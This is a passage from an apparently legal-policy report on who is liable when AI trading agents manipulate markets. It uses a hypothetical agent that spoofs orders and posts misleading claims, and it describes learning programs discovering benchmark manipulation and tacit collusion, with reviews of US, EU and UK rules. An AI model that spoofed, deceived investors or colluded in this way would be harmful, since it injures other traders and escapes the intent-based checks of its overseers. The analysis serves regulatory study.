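*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal, an "A-corp", which is a company that AI systems run and humans own. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. It would act only through a digital certificate, so that a court could tell which A-corp had made a given trade. The AI systems running it would need its money to pay for computing, so they would have a reason to avoid having to pay damages, even if they cared nothing for the law. They would also have a reason to keep control away from other AI systems that might waste its assets.

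That incentive is limited by how much the A-corp owns. An A-corp with $61,000 would be in the second row of the table. It would also have a reason to keep few assets in its own name, unless the law stopped it from paying out its profits.

#### Would personality protect the people who profit?

Critics argue that giving an agent legal personality would let the humans behind it escape responsibility. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) warns of victims pursuing "empty remedies against assetless AI defendants" while the people and companies that profit avoid liability. Suppose Dana put $50,000 into such an agent and owed nothing more if it deceived people. She could take out unlimited profits while risking only that $50,000.

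The usual reply is that company law already allows this. Dana could form a company today, put the $50,000 into it and have it open the trading account. If the company owed $420,000, she would normally lose only her investment. Lawmakers allow this limit because it encourages people to invest, but companies have to register and keep accounts, and courts can ignore the limit in cases of serious abuse. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) accepts that lawmakers could create corporate structures for AI systems if any limit on liability were transparent and subject to the rules that bind other companies. The paper also considers a precedent from Roman law, the *peculium*, a fund with which a slave could trade and which worked rather like a limited company. It gives this precedent less weight because it comes from laws made for slavery.

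The comparison with companies justifies less protection than Dana might hope for. Forming a company does not excuse people from liability for their own wrongs, so any claim that Dana was careless would survive. A law on agents would have to preserve claims against deployers, builders and developers in the same way, or it would give those parties more protection than company law does. Companies also have directors whom a court can disqualify or imprison. Delaware, where many US companies are registered, requires directors to be human, as Arbel and colleagues point out, whereas an A-corp's managers would not be.

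The A-corp proposal would require identifiable human owners, who could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. This answers much of the objection that legal personality would shield people from responsibility. But it also excludes agents without owners, for which legal personality seemed most useful.

### A stake posted in advance

An agent could instead put down a deposit before it trades and forfeit the money if it causes harm. Ethereum already requires a deposit from the operators of the computers that confirm its transactions, and they lose part of it if they break certain rules. An agent's deposit could compensate victims even if nobody knows who owns the agent.

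To cover the whole loss in Dana's case, the stake would have to be $420,000, 8.4 times the $50,000 the agent started with. If that money could have earned 5% elsewhere, tying it up would cost $21,000 a year. Honest agents would have to pay this too, and few small investors could afford it. A smaller stake would still help deter misconduct, as the $50,000 deposit in the table does, but it would leave most of the loss with the victims.

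Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, wants agents to trade as the economic equals of humans, without a human sponsor. Because a new agent has no assets to pledge, Xu proposes that it stake its reputation instead, in the form of a public score based on past work. A bad score might lose an agent future business, but it would not compensate the investors. An agent could also commit one large fraud, abandon its damaged identity and create another, though it would have to build up a new score.

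Someone must also decide when an agent forfeits its stake. Software can check whether a computer on the Ethereum network signed two contradictory records, but deciding whether a post about a company was misleading takes judgement. The scheme would therefore need a court or an arbitrator that both sides accepted.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance avoids locking up $420,000 for every agent. If the earlier estimate of $42 per account were the yearly cost, premiums of about that size would compensate victims in full, before the insurer's costs. An insurer can also charge more for an agent that both trades and posts. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution asked for a study of compulsory insurance. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* mentions it as a way to stop legal personality from becoming a loophole, but warns that such safeguards would require substantially restructuring existing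 law.

That price depends on agents failing independently, but agents that share a model may fail together. An insurer of 200,000 agents would collect $8.4 million. If a faulty update to a widely used model made 2,000 of them deceive investors, instead of the expected 20, claims of the same size would total $840 million. Insurers can limit how many agents they cover on any one model, or buy insurance of their own, but both make cover more expensive.

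Insurance can also weaken deterrence, because the insured party no longer bears the loss. Insurers usually respond by making customers pay part of each claim and by refusing to cover deliberate fraud. But if an insurer could treat the agent's deception as deliberate, it might decline the claims that the investors need it to pay. A compulsory scheme would have to require insurers to pay victims regardless, and let them recover the money from anyone who planned the fraud.

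### A register that names someone

None of this works unless somebody can be made to buy the insurance. Hadfield and Koh observe that AI agents have nothing like the identity and registration systems that people and firms rely on. Blycha and colleagues propose a register that ties every agent to an identified legal person. Companies and public bodies that joined would refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Arbel and colleagues also want a registry for A-corps, and argue that voluntary adoption would not be enough. They compare linking agents to people with the checks banks make on their customers.

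Xu objects in principle, because an agent that depends on a human intermediary remains a tool and cannot participate independently in the economy. The investors want that dependence, but a register would identify an owner without ensuring that the owner could pay. Dana's broker already knows who she is, and she still cannot pay $420,000. A fraudster could also pay someone with no assets to be the registered owner. A register would help the investors more if it required proof of insurance before an agent could join, as many countries do for cars.

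The agents that cause most concern would never apply for registration. Technical ways of binding an agent to a person might make false registration harder, but they cannot make an unregistered agent register. The exchanges, stablecoin issuers and computing firms that an agent needs in order to spend its money would have to refuse service to unregistered agents. Marino and Juels expect some agents to get round such controls by using firms in countries that do not enforce them. Refusing service can still make harmful software harder to use. In the Ooki case, the court ordered the firms hosting the DAO's website to take it down because the public reached the trading software through that site.

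## Can market manipulation be punished if no person intended it?

Market manipulation is conduct that gives false signals about an asset or distorts its price. Dana's agent did both. But most US rules against manipulation also require scienter (a guilty state of mind), and nobody in her case set out to mislead the market. EU regulators can fine a trader without proving intent, although criminal prosecutors there usually have to prove it.

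### Why purpose matters

Traders cancel orders all the time. Someone who has offered to buy 2,000 shares at $4.00 will withdraw the offer if bad news arrives, and firms that quote prices all day replace their orders whenever the market moves. Spoofing leaves the same record, an order followed by a cancellation, but a spoofer plans to cancel from the start and wants other traders to react to the order in the meantime.

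Prosecutors could prove intent against Michael Coscia, the first trader whom a US jury convicted of spoofing, because he had paid a programmer to write his trading software. The software placed a small genuine order on one side of the market and large orders on the other. It cancelled the large orders after some milliseconds, when anyone began to fill them, or once the small order had gone through. The programmer testified that Coscia wanted the program to act "like a decoy". In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction and rejected his argument that the spoofing ban was too vague.

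Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, points out that few cases will have such a witness. The evidence against Coscia also included his ratio of orders to completed trades, which was about 1,600%, compared with 91% for other traders. But a program that traded honestly 90% of the time and spoofed the other 10% would have a much less suspicious ratio.

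### What the US rules require

The Commodity Exchange Act covers futures, swaps and commodities, and the CFTC enforces it. The SEC enforces separate laws for shares and other securities.

| Rule | What it forbids | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing ban in the Commodity Exchange Act | Placing an order with the intention of cancelling it before anyone fills it | Intent |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Fraud and deceptive schemes connected with futures, swaps or commodities | At least recklessness |
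| CFTC Rule 180.2 | Creating an artificial price, or trying to | Specific intent to affect the price |
| Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and SEC Rule 10b-5 | Fraud and manipulation connected with securities trades | Intent or, in most courts, recklessness |
| Section 17(a)(2) and (3) of the Securities Act | Misleading statements and practices in the sale of securities | Negligence |

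When the CFTC adopted Rule 180.1 in 2011, it defined recklessness as a departure from ordinary care so great that it is hard to believe the person didn't know what they were doing. Negligence and honest mistakes don't count as recklessness. The CFTC does not have to show that the deception moved the price or that anyone relied on it.

Rule 180.2 is harder to use. According to an analysis on vLex, the CFTC must prove that the trader could influence the price, that the trader specifically intended to push it away from what supply and demand would produce, that an artificial price existed, and that the trader caused it. Proving an attempt requires only the intent and one act towards it, according to FIA's *CEA Manipulation Law Webinar* (2019).

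US law sometimes bans trades regardless of intent. The section that bans spoofing also bans buying a contract on an exchange for more than the lowest price on offer. The CFTC's 2013 guidance applies that ban whatever the trader intended, because Congress did not make intent part of the violation, though the CFTC said it would not pursue a single, purely accidental trade. The ban works without proof of intent because anyone can check the order book for a cheaper offer. Spoofing is harder to judge this way because it depends on whether the trader meant to cancel the order, which the order book does not show.

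### Whom could a US authority charge over Dana's agent?

The agent traded shares, so the case would go to the SEC. King & Spalding's *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement* lists several securities rules that authorities use against spoofing, and says that all of them require proof that an individual intended to cancel the orders. On the facts given, neither Dana nor anyone at the three companies intended this. Criminal prosecutors could use the wire fraud statute, but Ropes & Gray (2026) see similar difficulties when an algorithm develops a manipulative pattern by itself.

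A charge based on recklessness would depend on who knew the agent might spoof. Dana was careless to leave it unwatched, but most private investors would not have known of that risk. If she had noticed the cancelled orders and understood them, leaving the agent running would look reckless or worse. The same goes for a builder whose tests had shown the agent spoofing, or a developer that knew its customers' agents were doing so. The broker could see the orders, but it would be reckless only if it had recognised the pattern and let it continue.

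The SEC would have a better case over the posts. In *Aaron v SEC* (1980), the US Supreme Court held that the SEC does not need to prove scienter under two of the three parts of Section 17(a). One of those two parts forbids obtaining money through an untrue or misleading statement of an important fact when selling securities. Dana's agent posted about the company and then sold its shares for $51,000. The SEC would have to show that the posts misstated facts rather than just expressing enthusiasm, that they helped bring in the money, and that a reasonable person would have supervised the agent. If it succeeded, it could seek a penalty and the $11,000 profit. Most courts do not let investors sue under this section themselves.

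Dana might therefore face a penalty for what the agent said but not for its deceptive orders, although both served the same scheme.

No regulator appears to have punished anyone yet for manipulation that an AI agent devised by itself. In December 2024, the CFTC's staff reminded firms that existing requirements apply to AI, but did not explain how the rules on intent would work. As of mid-2026, according to LexBlog, the CFTC had still not issued guidance or brought a case that would settle who is liable.

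Recent enforcement has concerned schemes run by people. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) reports an SEC suit over a supposed AI trading platform that allegedly took $12.5 million from more than 300 investors. According to the SEC, the AI trading signals never existed. *Hedge fund founder faces five years in prison for extensive market spoofing* (Appel, 2026) covers a case against a fund's human founder.

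### Manipulation through genuine trades

An agent can also distort a price without lying or cancelling orders. Law professors Michael Barr and Gabriel Rauterberg and computer scientists Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman worked together on experiments that test whether a program can learn to do this. *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (Rauterberg, 2025) summarises the results.

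A program traded in a simulated market with profit as its only goal. It also held a contract whose value depended on a benchmark, the average price of all trades weighted by their size. It learned to trade heavily at a loss, because this moved the benchmark and the contract gained more than the trades lost. Programs trained with two different reinforcement-learning methods both found this strategy.

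In a hypothetical example, an agent has a contract that pays it the day's average price on 100,000 shares, which would normally be $10.00. The agent buys 10,000 shares at $10.50 and sells them at $10.00, losing $5,000. If its buying raises the average to $10.20, it receives $20,000 more under the contract, for a net gain of $15,000. The other party to the contract loses $20,000. The other traders in the market gain $5,000 between them, so they have no reason to complain. Rauterberg reports the same pattern in the simulations.

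This strategy is particularly hard to deal with under US law because every trade is real. Federal courts disagree about whether genuine trades alone can ever be manipulation. The court in *SEC v Masri* (2007) thought they could, but only if the trader intended to affect the price artificially and had no legitimate economic reason for the trade. It called the definition of manipulation entirely subjective. Under that test, a person who followed the strategy deliberately could be liable, but a person whose program found it without their knowledge would not be.

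### The EU starts with the effect

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation has applied since July 2016. Article 12 bans orders and trades that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that keep a price at an abnormal or artificial level. This part of the definition expressly includes cancelled orders and algorithmic strategies, and it does not mention intent. A trader has a defence if she had legitimate reasons and followed an "accepted market practice", but regulators have formally accepted very few practices. Spreading false statements counts as manipulation if the person who spread them knew or ought to have known that they were false or misleading.

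Suppose Dana lived in France and the shares traded in Paris. The regulator could argue that the cancelled orders breached Article 12 because they made demand look stronger than it was, and that the orders were legally hers. For the posts, it would also have to show that she ought to have known what the agent was saying. The regulation requires member states to set the maximum fine for an individual at €5 million or more, though the regulator must take her degree of responsibility into account. Some countries, including Germany, impose a fine only if the person was at fault.

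The companies would be harder to hold liable. The model developer and the agent builder placed no orders and published no posts, and the broker only passed on orders from its customer's account.

In 2010, the English Court of Appeal similarly held, under older UK rules, that market abuse did not require a purpose of misleading the market. It rejected the contrary argument of Winterflood, a firm that dealt in shares, and the regulator fined the firm £4 million.

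A separate EU directive from 2014 requires member states to make manipulation a crime at least when it is serious and intentional. Member states may go further, but under that minimum standard a prosecutor would have no case against Dana.

Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl argue in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021) that self-learning trading algorithms could discover old and new forms of market abuse without human instruction. In a summary of the article, Azzutti and Stiehl conclude that existing rules could stop working because they depend on intent and causation. This is convincing for criminal law and most of the US rules, but it overstates the problem for EU fines, because a regulator that can prove the agent sent a false signal does not need to know why. The regulator still has to notice the signal and trace it to someone.

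### Collusion without an agreement

Dou and colleagues' trading programs learned to hold back and to punish each other without communicating. Competition law generally does not prohibit this. In the US, the Sherman Act forbids a "contract, combination or conspiracy" that restrains trade, and the Supreme Court held in 1954 that firms do not break that rule merely by behaving alike. EU law forbids agreements and "concerted practices". In the *Wood Pulp* case (1993), the EU's highest court held that parallel prices prove such a practice only if nothing else could plausibly explain them. With learning programs, each one may have learned separately that holding back was profitable, which would also explain parallel prices.

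The answer changes if the agents' owners cooperate. Two firms that chose the same program because they expected it to collude might have an agreement, even if they left the details to the software. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that competing landlords gave the company confidential data and used its recommendations to keep rents high. However, most customers whose trading agents share a model do not know who the other customers are.

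Manipulation law does not cover a trader who buys less than he profitably could, because he makes no false statement and places no deceptive order. In explaining Rule 180.1, the CFTC also confirmed that traders may keep lawfully obtained market information to themselves.

The law's restraint has a practical reason. The legal scholar Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a court could not sensibly order firms to ignore what their rivals were likely to do. The economist Joseph Harrington has since suggested that software is different, because an authority can test it and ban programs that punish a rival for competing. Dou and colleagues ran essentially that test by forcing one trader to place an oversized order and watching how the other responded. A ban would have to distinguish punishment from ordinary caution, because an honest trader also changes her orders after an unexpected price move.

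### Replacing or finding the missing intent

Hall, in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, asks whether anything can substitute for scienter when no person is behind a financial crime. Any substitute has to catch agents like Dana's without punishing people who trade honestly.

#### Defining manipulation by its effect

Azzutti, in *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime*, proposes replacing the scienter test with one based on harm to the market. The new test would cover Dana's orders and the benchmark strategy, whether a person or an AI devised them.

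If the law defines harm too broadly, it could punish legitimate activity. If moving a price were enough to count as manipulation, the law would catch a pension fund that had to sell a large holding and an investor who published accurate research showing that a company was overvalued. The mutual fund company in the 2010 flash crash did enormous damage with a sale that had an ordinary purpose. Part of Article 12 requires a false signal, which protects most such investors. This requirement gives less protection to firms that continually quote prices, because they cancel most of their orders and a sudden withdrawal can make it look as if the demand never existed.

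#### Treating untested deployment as reckless

A court could hold that it is reckless to let an agent trade without testing whether it manipulates. When the CFTC was drafting Rule 180.1, a group representing petroleum marketers wanted the recklessness standard to impose stricter duties of diligence on users of automated trading. The CFTC adopted the standard but said it was not creating new duties of inquiry or diligence. A failure to test would therefore have to be so extreme that the person must have known of the danger. An agent builder that had read the research on spoofing and run no tests might meet that standard, but Dana probably would not.

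Testing can also miss rare behaviour. If one agent in 10,000 deceives other investors, as assumed earlier, a builder that simulated 1,000 accounts would have less than a 10% chance of seeing a case. It would need to simulate about 30,000 for a 95% chance. A large company could afford that, but a customer who assembled her own agent could not.

Lawyers who defend traders already think that the recklessness standard covers too much conduct. Yeres and Houck object to the CFTC's use of it against people whose genuine trades distort a price, because such cases used to require specific intent. With AI agents, a hobbyist who had nothing to gain could be liable because a bug made an untested program repeatedly cancel orders.

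#### Inferring purpose from the objective and the records

Courts routinely infer what people intended from what they did. Wellman wants the law to go further and "define intent in the context of an AI system", as Michigan News Source reports. A court could look at the agent's instructions, what it was rewarded for in training, its orders and any reasoning it wrote down. It could also ask whether the orders would have made sense if nobody had reacted to them. Without that reaction, Dana's agent would have had no use for the buy orders it cancelled. An expert could test this in a simulator by hiding the orders from the other traders and measuring how much the agent's profit fell.

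This evidence could show what an order was for, but not that Dana shared that purpose. She asked for lawful profit. To punish her on this basis, the law would have to treat the agent's purpose as her own, making her an intentional wrongdoer because of something she did not know. That is hard to justify if the penalty is prison, but easier if a court only makes her give up the profit.

A court that read too much into an agent's records could punish honest traders. For example, an agent may place a small order just to learn whether anyone is willing to trade, then cancel it. If the agent's log described this as "testing demand", a court might mistake the entry for evidence of spoofing.

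#### A duty to prevent manipulation

Another approach is to punish people for failing to take precautions. In December 2023, US senator Mark Warner introduced the FAIRR Act, which would have made people who deploy AI liable for its violations of securities law, without proof of scienter, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Rauterberg describes this as essentially a negligence standard and favours moving in that direction, with lower penalties and less attention to intent. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

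Bathaee reaches a related position with a different argument. He opposes strict liability because people cannot take precautions against behaviour they cannot foresee. He would keep the existing tests when AI only helps a person decide, and make liability for an autonomous system depend on how transparent it is, what limits its owner set and how closely the owner watched it. His objection to strict liability is too sweeping, since Dana could have withheld the posting tool without foreseeing a particular lie. His own test would also count against her, because her agent was opaque, she set it almost no limits beyond obeying the law, and she did not watch it.

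A duty of this kind still needs a definition of what it is meant to prevent. Since September 2025, large organisations in the UK have committed an offence if an employee or agent commits fraud for their benefit, unless they had reasonable procedures to prevent it. That law would probably not help here, because the underlying fraud requires a dishonest person, and software does not count as a person. A duty for AI agents would have to refer to an act that a court can identify without finding intent, such as a false statement of fact or an order that served only to mislead.

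The FAIRR Act's approach would require a deployer to prove that she had been careful. Senator Carl Levin similarly suggested to the CFTC in 2011 that traders should have to show that their conduct was not manipulative, but the CFTC left the burden of proof with the accuser. Shifting it would be hardest on small investors, who rarely document their precautions. Brokers might also protect themselves by limiting how often any agent can cancel an order. That would stop some spoofing, but an agent that was not spoofing might be unable to withdraw an outdated order and have to trade at the wrong price.

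## What do financial regulators require of the firms involved?

Regulators can avoid the question of what an agent intended by requiring a licensed firm to control whatever trades in its name or through its systems. They can penalise the firm for weak controls even if nobody meant to manipulate the market. This works best when the firm chose the software itself. Dana is not a licensed firm, the company that built her agent may not be one either, and her broker says it does not supervise the agent.

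### The US Market Access Rule

The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. It applies to brokers that can send orders straight to an exchange or to an alternative trading system, a private venue that also matches buyers with sellers. These brokers must set a credit limit for each customer and block any order that would exceed it. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or that appear to duplicate earlier orders by mistake. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) also requires them to restrict their systems to authorised people and make sure their surveillance staff receive an immediate report of every completed trade.

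The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It may hand some of the regulatory checks to another registered broker that knows the customer better, but not to the customer. The first broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) states that the rule covers all orders, whether a trader enters them by hand or a computer generates them. A broker therefore cannot excuse itself by saying an AI agent placed the order. The SEC first enforced the rule in 2013, against Knight Capital, a broker whose faulty software had flooded the market with orders.

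Dana's agent might still have passed every automatic check. It spent her own cash, so it would not have reached a credit limit, and $40,000 is a small sum to most brokers. The reports to surveillance staff would not have shown the spoofing, because they cover completed trades and the agent cancelled those orders before anyone could fill them. But the rule also imposes a wider duty to have controls reasonably designed to ensure compliance with every regulatory requirement that applies to market access. A regulator could cite that duty and ask why nobody had looked at the cancelled orders.

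The rule might not bind Dana's broker, because SEC staff say it does not apply to a broker that reaches exchanges only through another broker. The other broker must comply instead, and it sets its credit limit for the retail broker as a whole. A single $50,000 account would use very little of that limit. The rule also does not cover ordinary futures contracts, so it would not have applied to the E-mini program that helped start the flash crash.

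### The EU's RTS 6

In the EU, investment firms that trade by algorithm must follow RTS 6, a detailed standard under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms and markets. A firm must test an algorithm before using it and again after any material change. Its systems must be able to handle twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. It must limit the price, value and size of orders, the number of messages it sends to an exchange, and how often a strategy can repeat itself. It must also monitor trading in real time, keep records and be able to cancel all its open orders at once. Every year, its risk managers assess whether the firm complies, and senior management approves the result.

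ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains how the EU's markets regulator reads these rules. The briefing is not binding, but national regulators are likely to use it, and it settles several questions that agents raise:

- **Human approval.** Trading counts as algorithmic if software decides whether to trade, when, at what price or in what quantity, even if a person authorises each order.
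- **Outside suppliers.** A firm that uses someone else's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the rules. It must be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent.
- **Updates.** Firms should consider new tests after they retrain a machine-learning component or change supplier. They also have to watch for small changes that add up to a large one.
- **Explanation.** A firm must be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions.

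A trading firm that runs an agent on an outside company's LLM can't pass its regulatory duties to the model developer. The EU's AI Act adds little to those duties because it does not currently class AI trading as high-risk, though the EU reviews its list of high-risk uses every year.

The outcome is less clear if Dana uses a French broker. ESMA makes a firm solely responsible for unlicensed clients with direct electronic access, meaning clients who send orders to the exchange under the firm's trading code. An ordinary retail app probably does not provide such access. But under the briefing, a firm also counts as trading algorithmically if it executes orders produced by another market participant's algorithm. That passage seems to be about dealings between two professional firms. If it also covered private customers, the broker would be responsible for testing Dana's agent and could hardly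 let customers connect any agent they liked.

### The UK's Senior Managers Regime

A fine on a company falls mainly on its shareholders, so its managers may treat it as a cost of doing business. The UK's Senior Managers Regime tries to prevent this by making named individuals answer for particular parts of a financial firm. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms behave, can take action against a manager if it proves that:

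- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the manager was responsible for that part of the business at the time;
- the manager did not take reasonable steps, for someone in that position, to prevent the breach or stop it.

The FCA can fine the manager or ban them from the industry. The regime resembles Danaher's suggestion that managers should answer for a company's machines, but the reasonable-steps test guards against the injustice of the Yamashita case, because a manager who took reasonable steps is not at fault, regardless of what the machine did.

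Suppose a London trading firm ran an agent like Dana's. The manager in charge would struggle to defend herself if she had never asked whether the agent could post on social media or whether anyone reviewed its cancelled orders. She would be much safer if she had commissioned tests, removed the posting tool and acted on the reports she received. Nobody has settled how much testing is enough between those extremes. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) notes that firms have asked for clearer guidance on reasonable steps, and that a parliamentary committee told the FCA in January to publish some by the end of 2026.

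The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* describes reforms that give firms more flexibility but keep the regime's accountability standards. The regime covers only people at regulated firms, so it would not apply to Dana or, in most cases, to a model developer.

### Where agents strain these rules

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that LLM agents break three assumptions behind the existing rules on algorithms and models.

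Regulators assume that someone has written down the logic behind a decision, so that a reviewer can inspect it. An LLM agent can give its reasons in plain English, but those may not be why it acted. Regulators also assume that the firm's books show the system's full current state. But an agent also has its own memory, and a false report it stores on Monday can lead to a purchase on Friday without triggering any risk control.

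The remaining assumption, that a tested version will keep behaving as it did in the test, matters most for RTS 6. An LLM agent may make different decisions when given the same information twice. The developer may also update the model, so that the firm is no longer running the version it tested. A large trading firm can negotiate for advance notice of updates, but a retail broker may not know which models its customers have connected, and customers can switch models in minutes.

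The limits on orders are good at catching programs that trade too fast or in very large amounts, but Dana's agent could mislead buyers of a thinly traded share with a handful of modest orders. ESMA tells firms to apply size limits both to a large order and to the smaller orders an algorithm splits it into. But an LLM agent that makes a new decision each time could buy 1,000 shares ten times without ever placing an order for 10,000, so a broker would have to add up the purchases itself.

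Firms' own limits don't stop 20,000 customers' agents from all selling the same share on the same news. Each customer stays within her limit, and if the customers use several brokers, no broker sees the whole pattern.

### What US regulators have said about agents

US regulators have mostly told firms that existing rules still apply. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, requires each broker to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, says that this rule and others apply to AI as they do to any other technology. One of the dangers it lists, that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors or markets, closely matches Dana's case. The report suggests that firms track what agents do, restrict their actions and decide where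 a person should be involved, but it leaves the details to them. FINRA's *Agentic AI Graphic* (2026), published in January, states that it creates no new requirements.

FINRA's next report, published on 7 December 2026, is more specific. It suggests giving agents narrow access, keeping detailed logs of their activity and deciding who has authority to shut them down. It also suggests giving agents no access to systems for trading, payments or account changes. A quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026).

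That last suggestion is hard to reconcile with a product built to let agents trade. FINRA probably had in mind the agents that brokers use internally, and it was listing good practices, not prohibiting anything. Still, it would be odd for a broker to keep its own carefully tested agent away from the trading system while letting in thousands of customers' agents that it had never examined.

For futures and swaps, CFTC Staff Letter 24-17, a reminder issued in December 2024, likewise relies on existing rules. It does not cover Dana's agent, which trades shares.

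US bank regulators have excluded AI agents from their guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) with two other bank regulators in April 2026, replacing 2011 guidance on how banks should test and monitor the models they rely on. A footnote describes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and excludes both. The guidance therefore gives large banks detailed advice on statistical models that estimate loan losses, but not on agents that can spend money.

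The practical effect is limited because the guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and the regulators tell banks in the same footnote to use their general risk management for everything else. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, concludes that agents are not exempt from regulators' expectations. The regulators have also promised to ask the public for views on AI models, including agents. In July, three months after the guidance came out, that request was still only planned, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

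### What Dana's broker still owes its regulators

Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that members of Congress worry brokers could use disclaimers of supervision, like Robinhood's, to avoid the normal investor protections. A broker cannot legally do that through its customer terms, because Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act or the SEC's rules under it.

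The disclaimer may be accurate and still make little difference. The rules apply to the broker's orders and accounts, so a broker can comply without knowing how an agent thinks. These duties would remain in Dana's case:

| Duty | What the broker has to do | Where the duty runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Market access controls | Apply its limits and surveillance to the agent's orders | Another firm has the duty if the broker reaches exchanges only through that firm |
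| Supervision | Have a system suited to a business in which agents place orders | The system must be reasonable, which does not mean that it catches every case |
| Reports of suspicious activity | Tell the US Treasury about suspected illegal transactions of $5,000 or more | The broker must know of the problem, suspect it or have reason to suspect it |
| Records | Keep a record of orders, including cancelled ones | The broker does not have the agent's posts or Dana's instructions |

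FINRA warned in its December report that criminals increasingly hijack accounts to push up the price of small companies' shares. A broker that watches for this should at least notice an account that puts 80% of its money into one thinly traded share, repeatedly cancels buy orders and sells everything after a rise of more than a quarter. It could start asking questions without knowing whether a thief, Dana or an agent was responsible.

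A broker would find it much harder to claim ignorance of what an in-app agent does. The broker runs the agent, supplies its tools and can see the customer's instructions, so a reasonable supervisory system would presumably cover them.

If the broker's controls were inadequate, a regulator would probably fine the broker and order it to improve them, but this would not repay the investors who bought at $5.10. The investors might be able to use the regulator's findings as evidence of carelessness, but the restriction on claims for pure economic loss would still apply.

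### Is the agent's maker an adviser or a broker?

The rules described so far apply only to licensed firms. In the US, the company that built Dana's agent might need a licence as an investment adviser or as a broker, but LexBlog describes both questions as open.

Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an adviser is anyone in the business of advising others about securities for pay. A company that sells a trading agent by subscription seems to fit. The Supreme Court held in *Lowe v SEC* (1985) that publishers of genuine, impersonal investment newsletters do not have to register as advisers, but a trading agent picks shares for a particular customer. The company's best argument is that it sells a tool, and that Dana chose the goal and made the investment decisions by setting the tool to work. That argument is more convincing for a general-purpose AI app than for a product built to choose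 investments.

A broker is someone in the business of carrying out securities trades for others. An agent builder that charges a flat fee and sends every order to a licensed broker can fairly argue that it isn't a broker. That argument weakens if the builder takes a share of each trade's value, because regulators have long treated payment per trade as a sign of brokerage. In April 2026, SEC staff issued a statement on the related question of whether providers of certain software that prepares crypto trades must register as brokers. SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, raised concerns about both the process and the substance in its *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration of CUIs* (2026).

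A broker that hosts its own agent may have to register as an investment adviser. Brokers are exempt if their advice is "solely incidental" to their brokerage business and they charge nothing extra for it. In 2019, the SEC said that a broker with unlimited discretion over a customer's account has gone beyond incidental advice. An in-app agent that trades without approval resembles a broker with discretion. The broker would argue that the customer has the discretion because she wrote the instructions and can disconnect the agent.

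Dana would benefit more than the other investors if the builder were an adviser, because advisers owe loyalty and care to their clients but not to people who buy the clients' shares. The investors would gain only indirectly, because a registered adviser must keep written compliance policies and allow SEC inspections. Perhaps no regulator currently has a routine reason to ask an agent builder whether it tested for deception.

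In June, a group of House Democrats led by Foster and Sherman (2026) asked the SEC about brokers' duties and AI developers' accountability. They also asked whether existing securities laws are sufficient, according to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026). They requested answers by 31 July. The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reports that a search two weeks after that date found no public reply. SEC Chairman Atkins has indicated that he prefers flexibility. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026), he praised the SEC's decision in the 1990s to let new electronic trading systems operate under the rules for brokers instead of the heavier rules for exchanges. A similar compromise for agent builders would at least bring them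 under some supervision.

### Are the existing rules enough?

The most thorough official answer is the UK FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), which reports on a six-month study led by Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director. The study drew on responses from firms and consumer groups, a survey of more than 5,000 consumers, focus groups and a comparison with other countries.

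The Review describes five roles that a person can have when working with AI, which Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* sets out:

| Role | What the person does | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Uses AI as a tool | Helps with tasks |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts with the AI | Plans and acts with the person |
| Consultant | Decides | Recommends |
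| Approver | Authorises actions | Prepares or starts them |
| Observer | Monitors the results | Acts within agreed limits |

The labels are a little confusing because "consultant" refers to the AI, while the others refer to the person. Dana would have been an approver if she had left approvals on. With approvals off, she was supposed to be an observer, but she did not observe much.

#### The case for keeping the rules

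The Review concludes that the UK's framework "remains sound" and does not propose separate rules for AI. Principles such as taking reasonable steps do not depend on any technology, so regulators can apply them to products newer than the law. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* notes that no firm in the consultation wanted to change the accountability of senior managers. The Review also argues that personal accountability could restrain firms in a technological arms race, because managers could not just budget for fines.

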